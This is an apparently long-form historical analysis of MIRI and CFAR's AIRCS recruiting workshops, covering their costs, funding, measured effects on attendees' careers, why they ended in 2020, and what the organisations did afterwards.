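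Kmett wrote in early 2020 that he had attended about eight to ten AIRCS workshops. If he went to most of them after he was hired, he was at nearly every one held in that time. He knew that functional programmers would judge MIRI partly by what he told them, and he did not want to mislead them by having "done insufficient homework". He used the workshops to find out which ways of talking about AI risk worked for the "hardcore computer scientists and mathematicians" he usually met.

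He moved to Berkeley in 2019. At the end of that year MIRI described him as a huge help with recruiting, thanks to his contacts among functional programmers and type theorists, and said he had also contributed to its engineering projects. It did not say how many people had joined because of him. He has since left, led software at the chip company Groq, and founded Positron AI, which makes hardware for running AI systems.

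### What the expansion cost

MIRI planned to spend $2.8 million in 2018 but spent $3.75 million. That was more than the $3.5 million it had expected to spend in 2019 if it met its hiring goal, though it was still behind on hiring. In 2019 it spent about $6 million, around 70% above the original estimate.

MIRI's annual spending had therefore risen by nearly $4 million since 2017, when it spent $2.1 million. That is almost half a million dollars for each of the eight new research staff. This figure overstates the cost of a researcher, because the increase also paid for larger offices, workshops, extra operations staff and raises for people who had been working for well below market rates. But MIRI had to pay for most of these things in some form if it wanted engineers from Google, and in 2017 it had underestimated their cost.

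MIRI could afford the difference. Donors gave just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017. A cryptocurrency boom had boosted donations in 2017, when cryptocurrency made up 42% of the total, compared with 23% in 2018. The annual fundraiser at the end of 2018 raised about $947,000, well above the $500,000 MIRI needed to cover its expected budget but short of the $1.2 million it wanted in case it grew faster.

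Open Philanthropy provided a growing share of MIRI's income. Its 2017 grant had provided $1.25 million a year. In 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, and Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for many of its grants, listed "computer scientist workshops" among MIRI's planned activities. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded $7,703,750 over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received. With money still due from the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of what MIRI (2020) expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. About $1.46 million of the new grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with its partnership with him, and other funders provided the money.

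Open Philanthropy's yearly support was now almost nine times its 2016 grant, although it wrote that it saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in its earlier reports. A committee advising it on effective altruism grants set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The grant is therefore good evidence that those members had confidence in MIRI, but weak evidence about MIRI's research, which by then was mostly private.

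When the money arrived, MIRI was planning to repeat the expansion. It had told donors in December 2019 that it expected to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021. It had budgeted $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020, with a best guess of $6.8 million, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), most of the excess over the best guess went on moving staff out of Berkeley and protecting them during the pandemic. By then MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the research they had been hiring for. Some of the staff were leaving, as MIRI turned away from the work "they were particularly suited for".

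## What attendees did afterwards

In 2019, while the workshops were still running, MIRI and CFAR published three counts of where AIRCS participants went next, each based on a different definition of success.

### Three counts in one year

MIRI published the first count in May 2019, covering only people who attended the eight workshops in 2018. One of them had joined MIRI full-time and four had interned there. MIRI thought about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year, which proved optimistic. Several others had joined different organisations working on AI safety.

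According to CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019), eight alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety since the workshops began, and several more had gone into internships. Roughly half of the eight said that AIRCS had played a substantial role in the move.

CFAR gave the most detailed count in December. It reported that 12 graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and that, as far as it could tell, AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these outcomes. MIRI had hired six graduates. Others had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, to Ought, a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason, and to OpenAI's alignment team. By December, three of the 12 had left their posts, two of which were internships and one a full-time job, and none of the three was working in alignment research.

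The August and December figures are fairly consistent. If two of the 12 had held only internships, at most ten had taken full-time jobs, two more than in August. The figures for causal role are harder to compare. In August CFAR relied on alumni's own reports of a "substantial" role. In December it used its own judgement and a lower threshold, and it included internships. The share rose from about half to three-quarters, but the change of definition could explain the whole increase.

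MIRI may not have found all six of these hires through AIRCS. It had counted one in May, and five people joined its research staff during 2019, which would make six if all five had been to a workshop. In that case AIRCS was a step in every research hire MIRI made that year, including that of Evan Hubinger, who had already worked there as an intern. Going to a workshop would then have been a normal part of joining MIRI, and would not mean that MIRI had found the person there. The six may instead include interns or people in other roles.

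CFAR had a financial reason to track participants' careers. In describing one of its grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would judge CFAR mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's career paths.

### How many attendees that was

The sixteen workshops held by the end of 2019 had between 240 and 320 places. Twelve people are 4 to 5% of those places, and nine are 3 to 4%. If only the four or so people who in August called the role substantial count, the rate is 1 to 2%.

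These percentages are of places rather than people, and many participants came more than once. In the summer of 2019 MIRI and CFAR held a workshop for alumni who wanted to take the material further. If returning participants filled a quarter of the places, between 180 and 240 different people attended. Twelve would then be 5 to 7% of them, and nine would be 4 to 5%.

The count also came too early for some participants. Someone who first heard the case for AI risk in November 2019 was unlikely to have changed jobs by December. CFAR expected more alumni to move into alignment research, because similar programmes had often had effects a couple of years later. But three of the 12 had left within two years, so a later count would also have had to subtract departures.

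The low rate does not mean that few participants wanted to do this work, since MIRI was selective, as Arthur Milchior found out, and there were few other places to apply. CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five of the main groups: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Nine extra people would have been a large contribution to a field of that size, but it is much less certain whether the nine would have joined it without the workshops.

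### Whether they would have gone anyway

A job that someone takes after a workshop is an effect of it only if they would otherwise have done something else or taken the job later. CFAR admitted that it could not estimate this with confidence. It thought that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened if they had never met.

CFAR promised to explain its estimates in a document called "2019 Impact Data". Dan Keys, who was in charge of its impact reports, was working on the figures at the time of the December question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality AMA happening now*. On 30 December, CFAR's executive director told donors to expect posts from Keys about metrics soon (Telleen-Lawton, 2019, *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*). The document does not seem to have appeared. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists an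 impact report for 2017 but none for 2019. It is therefore unclear what test CFAR used to decide that nine of the 12 outcomes counted.

The best guide is the method that CFAR (2017) had used for its earlier programmes. CFAR surveyed all its alumni, and staff read the answers to judge whether each person was on a high-impact path, whether that path was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 met all three conditions. The method missed some people, because about half the alumni never filled in the survey, and staff marked about a quarter of those who did as "no" for lack of information. But it was also generous, because a path could count as high-impact for what the person might do in future, as long as they had taken concrete steps towards it.

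CFAR also asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. The interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. This was a good way to ask, because people tend to say, to be friendly, that a workshop helped them, and this question makes it flattering to say they would have done well anyway. The interviewers also asked about other influences, to keep CFAR's part in proportion. Staff wrote a profile of about two pages on each person, sent it to them for correction, and then considered what percentage of the change CFAR was responsible for.

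The procedure was thoughtful, and if CFAR used something like it for AIRCS, the nine deserve some trust. But the people who made the final judgement worked for CFAR, and the profiles were private, so nobody else could check them. CFAR also dropped five of the 29 people because it did not seem to have affected their paths much. That made sense for learning how CFAR's influence worked, but it means the 22 completed profiles cannot show how often CFAR had any influence.

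A workshop that picks its participants well will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Of the 22 alumni profiled in the 2017 findings, 12 worked directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it had already been a major focus for eight of them. Staff had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising on arrival. AIRCS picked well too, since Shlegeris handled admissions and some of the people he admitted had already applied to MIRI.

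The same difficulty affects a comparison that CFAR published two months before the first AIRCS workshop. CFAR rated how much each person's impact had grown and credited programmes focused on AI with about 3.3 times as much gain as ordinary workshops. This figure is the average of a ratio of 3.7, which gives every programme a person attended full credit for that person's gain, and a ratio of 2.9, which gives all the credit to the first programme. Neither ratio corrects for the fact that the AI programmes attracted people who already cared about AI. CFAR warned that the factors that predicted a gain had not necessarily caused it, but still concluded that special AI programmes were disproportionately likely to produce high-impact alumni.

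Some accounts of career changes are detailed enough to be convincing. Benya Fallenstein, who later began the predecessor of MIRI's new research directions, attended a CFAR workshop in July 2013. She had already collaborated with MIRI, which had discussed hiring her, but leaving her doctoral programme felt impossible and she could not say why. Shortly after the workshop, she talked with a CFAR staff member and used the techniques she had learned to work out what bothered her. The problems turned out to be fixable, and she made plans to join MIRI. The workshop plausibly mattered a great deal to her decision, though MIRI did not find her through it and it was not what persuaded her that AI was dangerous.

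Jessica Taylor's case is less clear. She used her CFAR workshop to think about her career and decided to work at MIRI. In a CFAR case study, she guessed that without the workshop she would probably have joined anyway, but later, and she put the chance that she would never have joined at 10% to 50%. Most people would call that a non-trivial role. If the same range applied to all nine AIRCS outcomes, the workshops would have added about one to five researchers to the field and brought the others in sooner. CFAR did not give such a range for AIRCS, so the calculation only illustrates how wide a range of effects "non-trivial" can describe.

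CFAR counted 66 alignment researchers in December 2019. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, and workshops had played a non-trivial part in the careers of at least 15. That is about 40% of those who had attended, compared with 75% of the AIRCS graduates. Part of the gap must come from people who attended after they were hired, since CFAR had run a workshop for MIRI's own researchers in November 2017.

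A randomised trial would have avoided these problems. CFAR had once run one for its ordinary workshop, and it could in principle have admitted half of a pool of suitable AIRCS applicants by lot. But so few people change careers that the trial would have needed about 280 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of 5% from a rate of 1%, at the usual level of statistical significance. That is roughly everyone who came in two years, and MIRI would have had to turn away the same number of programmers it wanted to meet. It would have been easier to write down each participant's career plans on the first day and compare them with what the person did later.

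### What the workshops cost CFAR

CFAR had seven core staff in December 2019, so the third of its staff time that went to AIRCS was the work of a little over two people. Over two years that comes to nearly five person-years, or somewhat more counting the larger staff of 2018, so each of the nine outcomes took at least half a person-year on average. MIRI's researchers and recruiters also put in time.

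The direct expenses are harder to estimate. MIRI's unplanned spending on the 2018 workshops was probably no more than about $53,000 each. If all sixteen workshops cost that much, the total was about $850,000, or $94,000 for each of the nine. Few employers would consider that a lot to pay to recruit a good engineer in the Bay Area. But if the workshops added only between one and four or five people whom MIRI would not otherwise have hired, the cost per additional person was between about $190,000 and $940,000, before salaries. The estimate therefore depends far more on how many people MIRI would have hired anyway than on exactly what the workshops cost.

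The workshops were also hard on the staff. CFAR reported that they worked nearly all their waking hours during a workshop and spent about a third of their working days at one. Keys alone worked at workshops for about 16 weeks of 2019. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR since it began, five said burnout was a substantial reason for leaving.

AIRCS did not cause all of this, because the figure goes back to CFAR's early years. AIRCS workshops also replaced other workshops rather than adding to the total number of workshop days, which CFAR had kept roughly constant for three years. But CFAR had considerably fewer staff in 2019 than in 2017 or 2018, so each employee had to do more. One reader suggested bringing an extra person to each event to handle practical matters. A former employee, who had taken over from someone with burnout and then left "fairly burnt", replied that a shortage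 of such help had little to do with the burnout.

CFAR thought its staff had too little time to learn and get better at their jobs. For 2020 it was considering three-month stretches of work with a month off between them. It also wanted to hire someone to help Keys gather and analyse data, which suggests that workload was one obstacle to measuring the results.

### Two later programmes

There is a more independent estimate for AI Safety Camp, which puts people interested in the subject into small teams. Each team spends several weeks on a project with a research mentor and writes up what it finds. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, concluded that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. They were about 70% confident in that range.

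Holton and Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 people from three camps held long enough ago for results to appear. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but published something afterwards, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because those people might well have published anyway. That left eight, or 7.9% of the 101. In a survey they also ran, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If none of the about 225 people who did not reply would have said the same, the rate was 1.6%.

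The camp's rate was 5 to 10% and that of AIRCS was 3 to 4%, a gap too small to show which programme worked better. Three differences in method favour the camp. Holton and Yagudin counted people, while the AIRCS figure is a share of places. They also allowed more time for careers to change, and they accepted a publication as a sign of success, whereas CFAR required a job or an internship. CFAR's low bar for causal influence favours AIRCS, since the camp's figure is meant to include only people who would not have entered the field without it. The camp drew people who were already interested in AI safety, while AIRCS accepted computer scientists who had barely thought about it.

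Arb Research was not fully independent either. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's two directors had attended the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the assessment as a typical example of the researchers the camp produced. Still, Holton and Yagudin published their method and their strictest estimate alongside the one they preferred, so readers can recalculate the result with other assumptions. They estimated that the camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, much less than the rough figure for AIRCS. The camps they tracked took place online, so there were no flights or venue to pay for.

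BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has estimated how many graduates of one course entered the field because of it. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 123 graduates, or 37%, were working more or less full-time on AI safety by the time of a survey in 2024, up from 18 when the course began. Based on the survey and the career plans that participants had given in 2022, BlueDot estimated that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been working in the field without the course.

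So about one newcomer in five owed the change to the course, or 6% of everyone who took it. If one in five also held for AIRCS, only two or three of its 12 graduates would have owed their positions to the workshops. The share may have been higher, because four days of conversation with MIRI's staff are more intense than a course, and because few other routes into the field existed in 2018. But it would have to be nearly four times as high to justify counting all nine as extra researchers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of training programmes, still leaves open what they would have done without the programmes, and identifies no simple way to find out.

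### What the counts left out

Salamon agreed that AIRCS caused some career changes, but she did not think they were the best way to understand its main purpose. She wanted to help people get oriented on AI risk alongside researchers who were doing the same. She also used the workshops to try out small temporary cultures in which research could flourish, hoping that MIRI and other teams would eventually adopt what worked. Adam Scholl, who wrote the December report for CFAR, said his personal guess was that effects other than new jobs made up about half of CFAR's impact, though he acknowledged that the evidence for them was harder for outsiders to assess.

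The counts also left out possible harm. In the question session, a reader asked whether the workshops put anyone off AI risk, and whether they aimed at successful computer scientists in general or at people of special interest to MIRI. None of the three totals would include someone who came home thinking the subject was strange, or someone who left useful work for a worse job at MIRI or elsewhere. CFAR had noted in 2017 that its method would tend to miss alumni who were doing less good because of its influence.

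A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors at the end of 2019 thought workshops like AIRCS were very valuable for bringing in technically talented researchers, whose scarcity was one of the field's major bottlenecks. The reviewer noted that the workshops had already led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere, but had no first-hand experience of them, so this was mostly an endorsement of the idea. The reviewer also warned that MIRI's secrecy could be hiding years of pointless work.

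That warning matters for AIRCS because half of the 12 graduates had gone to MIRI. CFAR conceded that its impact had "disproportionately benefited MIRI's research programs" and told donors who thought little of MIRI's work to lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly. About a year later, MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their new research. A donor following CFAR's advice would then have had to value the largest group of successes less, unless those graduates went on to do useful work elsewhere.

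Outsiders cannot easily find out what attendees did later, because CFAR named the graduates' employers but not the graduates. Edward Kmett, however, has written about attending. He went on to build hardware that makes AI run faster, and he may be one of the six MIRI hires that CFAR counted among its successes of 2019.

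## Why the workshops stopped

MIRI planned to increase the number of workshops to ten in 2020 and wanted to try new versions of the format. In its December 2019 appeal, it told donors that it usually drew its hires and job trials from AIRCS, and that it knew no better way to set talented people on the path to becoming strong AI researchers and engineers. The last workshop took place early in 2020. In March, MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas because of COVID-19, which also made it impractical to keep flying people in from around the world to share bedrooms for four days.

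The workshops stopped because people could not travel, and they never resumed, even after travel was possible again. By then MIRI had given up most of the research it had been hiring for.

### The end of the new research directions

In the December 2019 appeal, Soares also reported that progress that year had been "slower than expected", but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at a problem for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. Sometimes one tool turned out to fit three problems that had looked unrelated.

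His example of such a tool was order theory, the mathematics of relations like "is part of" or "has to come before". Some pairs in these relations can't be compared, such as two chapters of a book, neither of which is part of the other. A theorem that relies only on the general rules of such relations applies to both the parts of a book and the steps of a computation. A researcher who spots the common structure can avoid solving the same problem repeatedly.

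Soares was disappointed that clearing up his own confusion had taken so much of the year. He had expected exciting results sooner but still thought they would come "reasonably soon". MIRI added that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of work, and that it remained optimistic about turning more staff hours into faster progress. If that optimism was justified, it made sense to run ten more workshops.

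A year later Soares had changed his mind. In MIRI's December 2020 strategy update, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. The answer matters for judging the hiring plan, because better engineers might have rescued a good but badly executed idea, but not a wrong theory.

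He also gave up because the work was slow. MIRI's alternative to gradient descent had to be ready before anyone built a system with general, human-like ability, and Soares thought that with such a deadline it was better to drop a slow project and look for a faster one. Events have supported him, since developers still train the leading AI systems by gradient descent, and those systems improved so quickly after 2020 that foundations needing another decade of work would probably have come too late.

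MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put the news more mildly, as "less concrete progress than we expected". Soares's two reports are consistent, since people can feel steadily less confused without getting closer to something that works. He had also been open with donors about his disappointment in 2019. But his forecast of exciting results proved wrong within a year, and it had rested mostly on how the research felt to the people doing it.

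The pandemic stopped the workshops directly, and it may also have hastened MIRI's decision to move away from the 2017 research behind them. Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small groups in the countryside. MIRI reported that they tested the important questions sooner and changed direction more often, and it named the move away from that research as the biggest of these changes. Stopping the workshops probably also spared MIRI some waste, because ten workshops would have had 150 to 200 places for possible recruits to a project it was about to scale back.

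Some of the engineers and researchers left, some tried to rescue the old work, and others turned to new experiments. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory behind the old work. MIRI had no settled plan to recruit for. It was considering whether to house several approaches, commit to a new one once it found one with a real chance of working, or carry over ideas from the old research. Agent foundations continued, and produced MIRI's favourite public results of 2020. One was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. This work needed mathematicians, whom MIRI had always found in other ways.

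Not everyone at MIRI regards the expansion as a mistake. Sabien, who moved there from CFAR, later said the research push "didn't pan out" but was "absolutely the right bet", stressing that he was speaking only for himself. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have been referring partly to what MIRI tried next. The failure doesn't prove the bet was wrong, but outsiders can't easily judge its chances because they never saw the research.

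### The argument over CFAR as a hiring ground

In October 2021, Salamon explained why AIRCS had ended, in a LessWrong discussion that followed Jessica Taylor's criticism of MIRI and CFAR. One commenter had the impression that CFAR was by then about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true "for the last few years", with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. She said this was partly because MIRI had abandoned the research direction CFAR had most been trying to help it recruit for.

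This puzzled a reader who had seen people in the same discussion insist that the two organisations were completely different. A former CFAR employee answered that recruiting for MIRI had become a large part of CFAR's work only with AIRCS. Salamon then explained that MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to staff particular research programmes, which it had since discontinued. She called this the main reason there had been no AIRCS workshops since the vaccines, though COVID was also part of it.

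Salamon's account is convincing. She sat on MIRI's board and helped to run the workshops, and the dates fit, because MIRI announced its change of course just as the first vaccines were arriving. The figure of 60% is less certain. Salamon accepted it without saying what it measured, and AIRCS took up only about a third of CFAR's staff time in December 2019. The share reaches 60% only if it includes the summer programme and other help for MIRI, or if it measures importance instead of hours. Her emphasis was also different in early 2020, when she told Milchior that recruiting for MIRI was only one purpose of AIRCS. Both statements may be true, but the later one would have been more useful to somebody deciding whether to treat the workshop as a job interview.

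The reader was not fully satisfied either, objecting that Salamon's answer addressed the present, while outsiders mainly wanted to know whether the criticism had been fair. The reader called the answer misleading, though probably not on purpose.

Someone who had worked for about three years at each organisation argued that the two were distinct. He acknowledged that history, office space and staff tied them together, but denied that they had the same culture, followed a single plan or treated confidential information alike. A MIRI researcher mostly agreed, but thought that the shared lunch table had brought the two staffs together fairly often, and mentioned that MIRI had tried circling at its own retreats. None of this conflicts with Salamon's answer, because an organisation that recruits for another can depend on it heavily and still be a very different place to work.

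Salamon was harsher about CFAR than the commenter had been. She wrote that its actions had fallen well short of a straightforward, sincere attempt to make people more rational, and she put much of the blame on herself. She said she had steered the staff by telling them different stories about how their work would help save the world, and had withheld information to keep control of CFAR's plans, but had not told them anything she believed to be false. At a board member's request, she added that nobody had embezzled money, and she guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age. She did not single out AIRCS, though it was one of CFAR's biggest projects in those years.

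Meanwhile, CFAR had changed in ways that made a large joint series less likely. It had moved towards paying people by the hour, and it let staff and trained instructors use its venue and money for projects they cared about. Salamon no longer wanted anyone to have to pretend to believe a common story. She was still interested in running something like AIRCS if other groups would pay the direct expenses or send researchers, and she invited them to write to her.

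### The applicant who waited

A programmer named Viktoriya applied to MIRI for an engineering job on 26 February 2020, a few weeks before the office emptied. She describes what followed in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. On 2 March she took the Triplebyte quiz, as Milchior had for his first step. A week later Triplebyte told her she had done "particularly well", and on the same day Shlegeris turned her down. He attached a list of tasks that might change his mind, and she thought each would take about a week.

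She lived in Russia and wanted to leave, because she believed that her taxes helped pay for its war in Ukraine. Most American employers could apply for her visa only until a deadline that spring, so time spent on MIRI left her less time for other applications. She still spent the week on MIRI, working through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Shlegeris told her that this had impressed him and that he would be in touch about the next steps, but she heard nothing from him before the deadline passed. Two months later he wrote that COVID had disrupted MIRI's hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. According to her, nobody ever contacted her. She later learned that MIRI could apparently apply for such visas all year, so the deadline need not have mattered.

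By early 2021 she had heard that Shlegeris had left. She applied again and got an automatic reply in his name linking to the same quiz, so she asked publicly in *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021). Salamon, a board member but not an official spokesperson, replied that MIRI was hiring less because of the pandemic, and that some of its research programmes were also hiring less because they were regrouping. She knew of three recent hires, all in niche positions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he had prodded Shlegeris to get in touch and had updated the careers pages to give both reasons. Shlegeris confirmed that he still processed applications.

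Shlegeris gave Viktoriya some general career advice. Salamon offered to talk but did not reply to Viktoriya's two messages. Viktoriya took a machine-learning job in Germany and later won the US green card lottery.

She came to believe that COVID was mostly an excuse. She thought that by the end of February 2020 MIRI already had enough programmers and wanted people with new research ideas, and that it was awkward to refuse her again after she had done the extra task. That would explain why she never heard back, but the collapse of the research would explain it too, and it fits the other evidence better. Two months before she applied, MIRI was telling donors that it wanted about ten more research staff. She was right that the pandemic could not explain a delay of a year or more. Salamon and Bensinger had said as much when she asked, although she remembered the revised job advertisement as mentioning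 only COVID. But nobody told her that the job she was waiting for had largely gone.

The best-informed reply to her account came from a former MIRI employee who had managed one of its inboxes. MIRI tracked applicants in project-management software, but nobody checked whether any were being overlooked. Clear refusals were easy, but the staff put off deciding about borderline candidates, many of whom waited a long time or never got an answer. The former employee would now tell such people that they were on a waiting list with about a 90% chance of rejection, and thought that Shlegeris's way of refusing people while showing them how to impress him was better than leaving them in doubt.

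Other commenters pointed out that small organisations are slow and that recruiters at the largest technology companies also leave candidates waiting for an answer. Viktoriya reasonably replied that a rejected candidate can apply again in six months, while one who has been told to wait will look impatient or distrustful if they do. So an organisation that cannot hire this month does candidates a favour by rejecting them. In her case, the man who kept the waiting list had mostly left MIRI within a year, and the work people on it were waiting to do had been scaled back.

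### What MIRI, CFAR and Shlegeris did next

In August 2026 the AIRCS page on MIRI's website still carried a notice from 2023 that MIRI was not actively planning workshops, though it might run more in future. The old description and invitation to apply remained below the notice.

MIRI no longer follows Soares's 2018 preference for research over outreach, and now puts much of its effort into reaching the public and governments. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked its first anniversary with a post of the same title, giving away 1,000 electronic copies. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, an AI news and analysis channel, and reported that MIRI's Technical Governance Team had six papers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.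 The team also planned an eight-week research fellowship for early 2026, with between five and 20 places.

MIRI has found it harder to raise money. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, the first since the appeal that promised ten workshops (MIRI, 2025). It aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.6 million, along with all the matching funds on offer.

CFAR returned to its original work of running general workshops. After what it called "about five years of hibernation", it announced two pilot workshops, one in California in November 2025 and one near Austin, Texas, the following January. It now prefers to be called "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid implying that it is the only one. CFAR (2026) then advertised another general workshop of four and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area, from 30 September to 4 October, with classic classes such as the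 inner simulator alongside new material. Salamon is CFAR's executive director. CFAR is also short of money. On the funding site Manifund, it acknowledged that it had missed its fundraising goal, though the donations helped pay for the new workshops.

By early 2021, Shlegeris was doing only contract work for MIRI. He went on to help found Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how developers can safely use AI systems that may have the wrong goals. In early 2022, Redwood ran a three-week bootcamp in which programmers learned to build and examine neural networks. MIRI had wanted people who could prove things about Haskell code, but the bootcamp taught skills that any lab working on modern AI could use, so its graduates did not depend on a single employer.

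Later programmes have mostly followed that pattern. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator runs courses in London on the engineering behind machine-learning research, and BlueDot Impact offers a technical course in AI safety. MATS, which Viktoriya joined after she moved to the United States, pairs newcomers with established researchers. Its summer 2026 programme offered 120 fellows twelve weeks of full-time research with mentors from organisations including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It offered some fellows a further six months.
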